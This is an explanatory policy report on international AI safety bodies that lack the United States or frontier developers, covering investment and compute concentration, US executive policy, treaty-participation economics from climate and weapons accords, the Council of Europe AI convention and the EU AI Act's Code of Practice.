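# AI safety bodies without the United States or the leading developers: who joins them and what they change

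## Who builds frontier AI, and what bodies without them can try to do

Since 2023, governments have created bodies to test AI models, agree on safety standards for them or write rules for their makers. These include national offices, regional networks, treaties and United Nations bodies. Most of their members have no domestic company that builds the most capable models. Most of the companies that do are American, and the rest are Chinese. The US government has opposed or stayed out of several of the bodies.

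A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the leading developers are the few companies that train them. In late November 2026, the highest-ranked public model was Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta ranked below it, and the best Chinese model ranked lower still.

### Where the money, the chips and the models are

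*Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), a summary of Stanford University's yearly survey of AI, reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The world total was $344.7 billion, which leaves about $46 billion for all other countries. The Chinese figure understates the country's total investment in AI because the state also invests through "guidance funds", which put an estimated $912 billion into all industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023. Public money elsewhere narrows the gap much less. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), a study by the think tank Brookings, compares the European Union's planned AI "gigafactories", for which the EU hopes to raise 30 billion euros from public and private sources, with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend on capital projects in 2026.

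Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The remaining 18% probably overstates what other countries control, because American companies also run data centres abroad. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

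Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 "notable" AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier". Epoch AI's staff pick the models by hand, for a technical advance, historical significance or a high number of citations. Companies made 87 of the year's 95 models, and universities working alone made one. OpenAI released 19, about twice as many as all the listed places outside the United States and mainland China combined. The count is also slightly uncertain. The Asia Business Daily's *Stanford Highlights Eight Korean AI Models, Up from Five* (2026) reports that South Korea's science ministry asked for a recount and got three more models added. The ministry's later figures are 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for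 South Korea, so the order is unchanged.

How far China lags is disputed. By Epoch AI's capabilities index, American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese model close behind the best American one, with scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. But a 3% gap on one test can't be converted into months, and only three of the top 15 models on that test were Chinese. The late-November scores in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* are much further apart, at 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro on a broad index whose makers had recently changed their method. The same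 article gives a possible lag of nine months, as the United States closes the loopholes through which Chinese firms rented advanced chips elsewhere in Asia. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* also reports that Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations over the past year.

The dispute matters less to third countries than it does in Washington, because none of them hosts a frontier company whichever side is right. But the lag limits what they can achieve through agreements with American developers alone. Many Chinese models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them, so a capability that an American company agrees to keep behind safeguards may be freely available some months later.

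### Middle powers and their testers

In AI, a middle power is a state or bloc that hosts no leading developer but matters as a market, rule-maker or supplier. *Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), names the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. An episode in June 2026 showed their dependence on the United States. According to Brookings, a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users until the government lifted the controls.

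A middle power can build the capacity to test AI models without having a developer of its own. Evaluation means testing a model in a structured way to find out what it can do, such as break into computer systems, and how it can fail. What a tester can learn depends on model access, which ranges from the public product to unreleased versions without safeguards. An AI safety institute is a government body that evaluates models and studies their risks, usually without the power to regulate. Britain created one in 2023, now called the AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release because developers agree to it.

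The American counterpart, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is smaller. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. In November it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. The country where most of the developers are based therefore has one of the weaker government testing offices, which leaves some room for others.

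### What Washington asks of the developers

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, as Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) explains, but states including California, Colorado, New York and Texas have passed AI laws. The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The administration finished a testing framework by the start of August and kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results, or even confirm that a review took place.

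The framework is voluntary on paper, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system and adds that outsiders cannot tell whether it forbids developers to share models with foreign governments. That uncertainty matters for a safety institute in London or Tokyo.

Trump's statements are mixed. He called off a first signing of the order, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. At the end of September he signed an accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a Czech news report, and he has since agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, that AI needs safety measures. According to the same report, he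 rejects the fear that AI could escape human control and insists that nobody can hold back its development. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, says Trump strongly opposes any binding regulation. Overall, he accepts limits that companies set for themselves and resists robust regulation by statute, while his officials run a secret review that works much like a licence.

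The accord's signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting at the White House on 3 December, they agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. A committee of each company's board "will aim" to review compliance by 31 January as well.

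Congress may go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of them law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months.

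Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so if every Democrat voted in favour, it would need four Republican senators, which looks possible. Overriding a presidential veto would be much harder. It takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) accordingly treats the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

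### Three ways to be absent

A safety body can be "without the United States or the developers" in three senses, and it helps to keep them apart.

An AI safety body may not include the US government at all. The clearest example is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members.

The United States can also belong to a body without leading it. Two examples are the international network of national AI safety institutes, founded in November 2024, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. According to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, the present administration has pulled back from the OECD.

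A safety body may instead lack the developers, because no rule binds them and they do not cooperate. They may be holding back at a government's request. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. Anthropic did not hand over its Claude Mythos 5.1, but the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

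A country's membership in a safety body does not determine whether its developers cooperate with that body. The United States is not a member of the EU, but the EU's AI Act applies to American companies that offer models in Europe. If the United States signed on to a safety body, that would not by itself give the body access to American models. Even inside the United States, the Associated Press notes, the large developers can limit what independent evaluators see and can go without their evaluations.

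### What such a body has to work with

Six means of influence are open to it, and few bodies have more than two or three:

- Market access works because a company that wants a bloc's customers has to meet the bloc's terms, and Brookings credits access to the European market with having changed how large American technology companies behave.
- Law turns such terms into duties that a regulator can enforce.
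- Testing skill gives developers a reason to hand over a model early, since a good tester may find a danger that they missed.
- Supply-chain position matters because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, while Europe, Japan and South Korea supply memory, materials and chipmaking machines.
- Money and training attract governments that want to use AI and lack the computers or the staff.
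- Legitimacy, which comes mostly from wide membership, can make a standard look normal and a refusal look odd, though it compels nobody.

Countries that have leverage may not be willing to use it. Brookings argues against using supply-chain positions as pressure at all, because Washington could respond with licence conditions on advanced chips or tighter terms in cloud contracts. Governments could also favour local suppliers over American ones when they buy AI, but the Atlantic Council judged in early 2026 that this was still more a risk to American firms than a reality. ECFR finds that most middle powers are, for now, uninterested in joint regulation. Japan's AI law and India's light-touch rules both put innovation first. ECFR therefore proposes that the middle powers start by developing AI together and leave governance for later.

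### Four questions, and why signatures do not answer them

To judge whether a body of this kind has any effect, one has to ask:

1. Who joined, and at what cost? The cost may be money, a legal duty or trouble with Washington, and a state that pays one has shown that it wants something.
2. What do members get that outsiders do not? Political scientists call this a club benefit: something of value, such as early test results or cheap computing power, that a body can withhold from non-members. Without one, a government has little reason to join and less to comply.
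3. What did any developer do differently? A delayed release would count, or a model handed to testers, or a changed safeguard, provided that the company would not have done the same anyway. That proviso is hard to check when companies also make voluntary promises at home.
4. How does the body relate to global initiatives? It may compete with them for members and attention, or supply them with tests, staff and agreed methods.

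Organisers announce the number of signatories first, but a signature is weak evidence of what a country will do if it can also join a rival project. Kazakhstan joined WAICO and also signed the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains with 24 signatories. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August, telling governments that Pax Silica is a commitment and that they cannot combine it with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. If the United States did enforce that rule, a country that signed a rival text could lose its place in Pax Silica, so its signature would be better evidence of its intentions.

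Most of the governments that sign these texts have no frontier model of their own, so their signatures can change a model only if a developer responds. Signatures from developers bear more directly on the models, but someone still has to check that the developers comply. By early November the Trump administration had not said how it would monitor whether the six companies keep to their accord.

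## Treaties the United States did not ratify: climate, landmines, nuclear weapons and AI

An AI safety treaty burdens only its members, but if it makes AI safer, everyone benefits, including the states that stayed out. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and they call it free-riding when someone enjoys the benefit without contributing to it. Climate and weapons treaties have faced the same problem for decades, so there is a theory of when states join and a history of past treaties to test it against.

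States usually join a treaty in two steps. A government first signs the treaty to declare its support and later ratifies it, often after a vote in parliament. Ratification binds the state once the treaty is in force. The United States signed but did not ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the Council of Europe's convention on AI. It did not sign the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons.

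### Why stable treaties tend to be small

No authority can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or stay in it. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) asked which agreements can hold without such an authority. In his model, identical countries each choose whether to contribute. Each contribution has a cost c for the country that makes it and gives every country a benefit b. Because c is larger than b, a country that contributes alone is worse off, although all countries would be better off if all contributed.

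*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett 2013) describes the usual model of how countries join a treaty. Countries first decide independently whether to join. The members then do what is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself, which in this case is to contribute nothing. A treaty is self-enforcing if, given these choices, no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

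If a treaty has k members and they all contribute, each receives a benefit of k × b at a cost of c. They will contribute only if k × b ≥ c, and the stable size is the smallest whole number k that meets this condition. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum (2021) give essentially the same rule with the cost set to 1.

With ten countries, b = 1 and c = 3.5, k is 4. Three members would each receive 3 and give up 3.5, so they would not contribute. Four would each receive 4 and give up 3.5, a net gain of 0.5. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then stop contributing and the country that left would lose its gain of 0.5. A fifth country would not join, because it receives 4 without contributing and would be left with only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 as a member.

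Each outsider gains eight times as much as each member. The four members and six outsiders together gain 26, which is 40% of the 65 they would gain if all ten contributed. With 100 countries, the coalition would still have four members and would achieve 4% of the gain from full cooperation.

Raising the cost to 9.5 makes all ten countries join, because the benefits from nine contributions no longer cover it. But each country then gains only 0.5, or 5 in total. Barrett finds more generally that the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation falls as the total gains from it rise. Nearly 200 countries can sustain it only when the gains are small, "when a global agreement isn't really needed". A long list of members is therefore a reason to check whether the treaty requires anything of them.

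The model leaves out a lot. The Bochum slides note that people in experiments do not behave as the theory predicts, and that some contribute only if others do. The model also assumes that countries are alike, which is an especially poor assumption for AI. Uruguay would give up almost nothing by promising to restrain frontier developers, and its promise would make almost nobody safer. The United States would give up a lot by making the same promise, but would also make many people safer.

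Barrett's 2013 paper also finds a case in which large treaties are easy to sustain. A disaster must strike if total effort falls below a known threshold, and it must be much worse than the effort needed to avoid it. Barrett's example is an experiment by Milinski and colleagues. Six players had €40 each, and if they contributed less than €120 in total, each had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. Only five of ten groups reached €120, but the players were not allowed to communicate. Barrett calculates that under a treaty each player would contribute €20 and keep €20. Nobody would withdraw, because the other five would then cut their joint contribution to €84, and the player who left would have to contribute the remaining €36 and keep only €4.

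When nobody knows the threshold for catastrophe, countries are again tempted to free-ride, because a little less effort makes disaster only slightly more likely. This harder case probably applies to AI, since nobody can say at what level of capability a system would become catastrophic.

### Charging the outsiders

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed making it more expensive for countries to stay out of climate agreements. He starts with a simple model of identical countries that cut emissions, in which only coalitions of two or three are stable. Ten such countries would form five pairs, and the resulting carbon price would be double the price without cooperation but a fifth of the efficient price.

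In a climate club, members would agree on a minimum carbon price, for example $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on the goods' carbon content, because its only purpose is to get countries to join. Nordhaus calculates that a fairly low tariff would bring high participation, as long as the agreed carbon price is no higher than $50 per ton.

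The ten-country example shows why this can work. Once four or more countries are contributing, a country that joins gives up 3.5 and gets back 1 from its own contribution, a net loss of 2.5. Any penalty above 2.5 therefore makes joining the better choice, however many members there already are. All ten countries join, the total gain rises from 26 to 65, and no country ends up being penalized.

Getting started is harder, because a tariff hurts outsiders only if enough countries impose it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a coordination game in which joining is worthwhile if enough others join but may not be otherwise.

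Nordhaus also requires that members can exclude or penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves. A club of countries without frontier developers would struggle to meet that condition. If it penalised outsiders by shutting out American models, its own companies and public services would lose the best models available, while the developers would still have the American market.

### Kyoto and the Russian veto

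An entry-into-force threshold is the number or kind of ratifications that a treaty needs before it binds anyone. It makes early ratification less risky, because a state does not have to comply until enough others have ratified too. A threshold can also let one state block the treaty for all the others, as nearly happened with the Kyoto Protocol.

Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997. High-income countries agreed to limit their emissions to 5% below 1990 levels over 2008 to 2012, according to *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* in Issues in Science and Technology. The protocol could take effect only once 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together had produced at least 55% of the industrialised world's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

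The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if the industrialized countries that ratified it had produced at least 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had produced 36.1%. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The other countries together had produced 63.9%, including Russia's 17.4%, so without Russia they could reach at most 46.5%. Japan, with 8.5%, could not have blocked the protocol alone, because the rest would still have had 55.4%. If the United States had ratified, Russia could not have blocked it alone either, because the remaining countries would have had 82.6%.

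Russia used its position to obtain a larger allowance for the carbon that its forests absorb. In May 2004 the EU also agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin then promised to speed up ratification. The protocol required little of Russia, whose emissions had fallen far below its target when Soviet industry collapsed. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

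Barrett's 2013 paper attributes Kyoto's failure mainly to the lack of an enforcement mechanism. Canada, whose emissions were well above its target, announced its withdrawal in 2011 and faced no penalty for it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has trade sanctions against non-members, and nearly every country joined it. The contrast supports Nordhaus, though not conclusively, because replacing ozone-destroying chemicals was much cheaper, relative to the harm avoided, than replacing fossil fuels. Barrett's 1998 paper warned before the Kyoto text was settled that Montreal's success could carry over only if the underlying payoffs were favourable.

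### The landmine ban

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. It needed only 40 ratifications to take effect, and did so in March 1999. By late 2025 it had 166 members, although it imposes no tariffs or other penalties on countries that stay out. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

Barrett's model can account for such a large membership because most members gave up little by joining. Few of them expected a land war or depended on mines to defend a border. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, giving up mines became riskier for Russia's neighbours. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in the summer of 2025, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026, leaving about 160 members. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in, so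 a border with Russia does not fully explain the withdrawals. Ukraine declared its membership suspended, although the treaty does not provide for suspension. A member that gives notice while engaged in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends.

The landmine ban seems to have had some effect on states outside it. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines and about a dozen still do, and open trade in them has almost stopped. American policy moved towards the treaty's terms but never fully met them. President Obama limited the use of these mines to the Korean peninsula in 2014, President Trump lifted the limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. But in 2024 Biden agreed to send mines to Ukraine, a member of the treaty.

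It is hard to tell how much of the American restraint came from the treaty, since Congress had already stopped exports in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. Russia has not shown similar restraint and has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine. So at best, a ban without the major powers made landmines harder to defend in public, which mattered most in countries whose governments were already uneasy about them.

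### The nuclear weapons ban

Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons hoped to achieve the same effect with a weapon that its owners value far more. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty. In October 2020, as ratifications neared the 50 required for it to take effect, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified it and urged them to withdraw. None did, and the treaty took effect in January 2021. More than 70 states now belong to it.

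None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and neither has any member of NATO. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands sent observers to the first meeting of the treaty's members in 2022, but no NATO country sent any to the third in March 2025. China's estimated nuclear stockpile more than doubled between 2017 and 2025, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Campaigners can point to banks and pension funds that stopped investing in makers of nuclear weapons, but no government has given up a warhead because of the ban.

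The members of the nuclear ban treaty had no warheads to give up, and most had already promised in other treaties not to acquire any. In the terms of Barrett's model, joining required almost no sacrifice from them (c) and gave everyone else almost no benefit (b). The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* suggests that a United Nations treaty on AI could face similar problems with ratification. Countries without frontier developers could bring such a treaty into force among themselves, but it would then bind the states with the least AI development to restrain.

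### How the AI convention came to treat companies gently

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. It started work on AI in 2019, and its members negotiated a treaty text from 2022. According to the Council of Europe, the EU and 11 non-member states also took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Australia. China and India did not. The resulting Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature on 5 September 2024.

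*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) uses interviews to reconstruct the negotiation, which the European Commission and the United States dominated. The Commission was still working on the EU's own AI Act, so it slowed the talks until it received a mandate from EU governments in November 2022. The Biden administration wanted democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, partly with China in mind. But Congress had passed no general AI law, and the American negotiators could not promise to regulate companies.

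Whether to cover private companies became one of the main disputes. The EU wanted the convention to cover them by default, with states able to opt out. The United States wanted them left out unless a state chose to include them, and insisted that it could not sign otherwise. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the American approach, which largely prevailed. Hoxtell credits the Commission with winning one concession, a requirement that each state declare how it will deal with companies.

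The treaty text (Council of Europe, 2024) requires every member to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, a member must still "address risks and impacts", but it may either apply the convention's principles and obligations to them or take "other appropriate measures". A member therefore may not ignore private AI altogether, though the text sets no minimum for what it must do. This is somewhat stricter than Hoxtell's account, which describes most private-sector activity as exempt.

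The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists only three declarations on how the convention will apply to private companies. Norway will apply the convention's obligations to them, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. The remaining signatories can wait until they ratify to choose.

The two sides' positions were reversed on national security. According to Hoxtell, American officials wanted the convention to cover it, so that governments with poor human rights records could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments had insisted on a national security exemption in the AI Act, and the Commission had no mandate to accept a narrower one in the convention. The final text lets members exempt activities that protect their national security, provided these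 respect international law, and excludes national defence entirely.

Companies saw early that the convention posed little threat to them. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among the participants, but private-sector attendance fell considerably after a consolidated draft appeared in July 2023. American companies expected no new rules from the convention, and companies in the EU faced the AI Act anyway. There is no sign that any leading developer has changed a model or a release because of the convention.

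The other negotiators gave up firm rules for companies partly to keep the United States in, but so far it has only signed the treaty. Hoxtell judges American ratification highly unlikely under President Trump. It would require two-thirds of the Senate, so Democrats would need Republican votes, and the president would still have to complete the process. Similarly, American negotiators pressed for emissions trading at Kyoto and got it, but the United States did not ratify the protocol.

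### What members would have to do

The convention sets out principles for AI systems, such as privacy, equality, transparency and reliability, but no detailed rules. Each member decides how to put the principles into its own law. Members must ensure that people whose rights an AI system significantly affects can get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to an authority. They must also ensure, as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with a machine.

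Article 16 is the part closest to AI safety. It requires members to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must include monitoring, documentation and, "where appropriate", testing before a system's first use and after significant changes. Each member must also consider whether certain uses need a ban or a moratorium.

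The convention leaves large gaps for frontier models. It does not apply to research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, so it would usually not cover a dangerous capability that appears inside a laboratory. It also does not require developers to give governments access to unreleased models.

Members must set up independent oversight at home and report on their work within two years of joining. A Conference of the Parties, made up of member state representatives, would discuss problems and make recommendations. Members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means and face no fines or trade penalties.

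Joining the treaty also brings few exclusive benefits. The Council of Europe and the Alan Turing Institute developed HUDERIA, a voluntary method to help governments assess risks, and about 100 people from 30 countries attended a training session on it in June 2025. States that have not signed the treaty can use the method too, which helps it spread but gives them no reason to join. However, outsiders cannot get a seat at the Conference of the Parties, and Hoxtell thinks some states might ratify because they want to shape its early decisions.

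### One ratification out of five

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: 15 member states of the Council of Europe, the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June (Council of Europe, 2026). Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May at a meeting in Moldova, according to another notice from the Council of Europe (2026). SUD.UA's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reports that the European Parliament had earlier consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions.

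The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three member states.

The convention was not in force in early December 2026. It takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four states had ratified on 24 October, it could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027. Some web pages contradict this. An August 2025 update to Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, reports that the treaty had enough ratifications and would take effect that November. It lists Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified, but the treaty record shows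 no ratification by any of them.

No single country can block this treaty the way Russia could block the Kyoto Protocol, because the threshold for entry into force does not depend on a country's size or share of AI development. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay could bring it into force with the EU. The threshold is therefore easy to reach, but reaching it would be little evidence that the treaty covers frontier AI development.

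Entry into force would matter for membership, however. Only Council of Europe members, states that took part in the drafting and the EU may sign. Other states can join only once the convention is in force, and only if they are invited with the consent of every existing member. Brazil, Chile, Ghana and South Korea cannot become full members yet, but according to Hoxtell they were among the countries interested in becoming observers.

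The EU ratified first because doing so added very little to its existing obligations. Its officials knew during the negotiation that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the convention. Other signatories may still have to write new laws. Portfolio, a Hungarian news site, adds a political reason for delay: the Conference of the Parties is not a court, but its interpretations could gradually narrow governments' freedom to regulate, while their competitors make no similar promise.

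In an analysis reported in Portfolio's article, the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law". It is hard law in form because it is a treaty rather than a declaration or a code of ethics, but until it takes effect it works mostly as a signal. Governments that sign can present themselves as supporters of the first binding international AI treaty, and the text is broad enough that signing forces no immediate change in their laws. This fits the record of 21 signatures and one ratification, which came from the signatory that had the least left to do. The record also resembles what Barrett's model predicts for a treaty without penalties, though slow parliaments could explain some of the delay.

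Signing a treaty without ratifying it still has one legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, though it accepts much of it as customary law. The duty ends once a signatory makes clear that it will not join the treaty, as the United States did with the International Criminal Court in 2002. For the AI convention, this duty would forbid a signatory from openly working against the convention's purpose, but it does not require any government to pass a law or test a model. The convention's wording is also so loose that it is hard to name an ordinary policy decision that would clearly breach the duty.

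## The EU AI Office and its Code of Practice

The EU could ratify the AI convention with little effort because its own AI Act already places stricter requirements on companies. The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies, and those that breach it can be fined or ordered to take the model off the market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies. The Act binds all 27 EU countries, so no government had to decide whether to join. Developers could choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025 that describes one way to comply with the Act.

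### What the Act requires

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform many different tasks. Their providers must document the model, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach that number. *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, puts the number of companies with models above the threshold at five to 15 worldwide.

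These companies must notify the Commission of such a model, test it (including by attacking it to find weaknesses), assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks. Releasing a model as open source exempts a provider from some basic paperwork but not from any of these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. This rule matters most for Chinese developers, many of whose best models are free to download.

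The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Providers of models that were on the market before that date generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

### A substitute for technical standards

The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk but doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. EU product law often works this way, with legislators setting the goal and European standards bodies writing the technical detail. A company that follows the resulting "harmonised standard" is legally presumed to comply.

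No such standard for frontier models existed when the duties began, so the Act lets providers rely on a code of practice until one appears. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the Code in about nine months, faster than most standards are written. However, it offers weaker legal protection than a standard. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

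The Code also often requires signatories to match the "state of the art" in assessing and reducing risk, meaning the best methods available at the time. This keeps the text from going out of date as the field advances. But the developers employ many of the people who invent those methods, so they partly set the standard they are held to.

### What a signatory commits to

Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The safety and security chapter is only for those with systemic-risk models. It contains ten commitments, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises measure by measure. For a new model, the main steps are:

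1. The developer writes a safety framework, a document on how it will judge and reduce risks. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days.
2. It lists the systemic risks that the model could pose and writes scenarios for each. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.
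3. It analyses each risk by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. Lighter tests also take place during development, at trigger points that the developer has fixed in advance, such as a given amount of training.
4. It compares the results with risk tiers that it defined beforehand, leaving a margin for error. At least one tier must lie beyond anything its models have reached. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withdraw it.
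5. It applies safeguards, such as filtering the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests and releasing it in stages. It must also protect the model from theft, unless a more capable model is already free to download.
6. By the release date it sends the AI Office a report on why the risks are acceptable. The report includes five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, any reports by outside evaluators, and an outline of development plans for the next six months. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the report at least every six months.
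7. After release it monitors how people use the model and gives enough independent evaluators free access to its most advanced versions, including versions with minimal safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith.
8. It reports serious incidents to the AI Office. The deadline is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

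The developer must also make named executives responsible for these risks, protect whistleblowers and keep records for ten years. It must publish summaries of its framework and reports only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The fourth step is the weakest because each signatory defines acceptable risk for itself. It must justify its definition, but the Code sets no numerical limit on that risk. A developer with lax risk tiers could follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model, unless the AI Office objected.

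The AI Office has started to narrow this freedom through the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that it chairs. In July 2026 it addressed "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer argue that its model adds little to the danger from available models. According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, an article on the German site digital-magazin.de, the AI Office will accept such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. This restricts competing developers, each of which could otherwise point to its least careful rival.

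### Who signed, and why Meta did not

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Cohere from Canada, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Neither Meta nor any Chinese developer is on the list.

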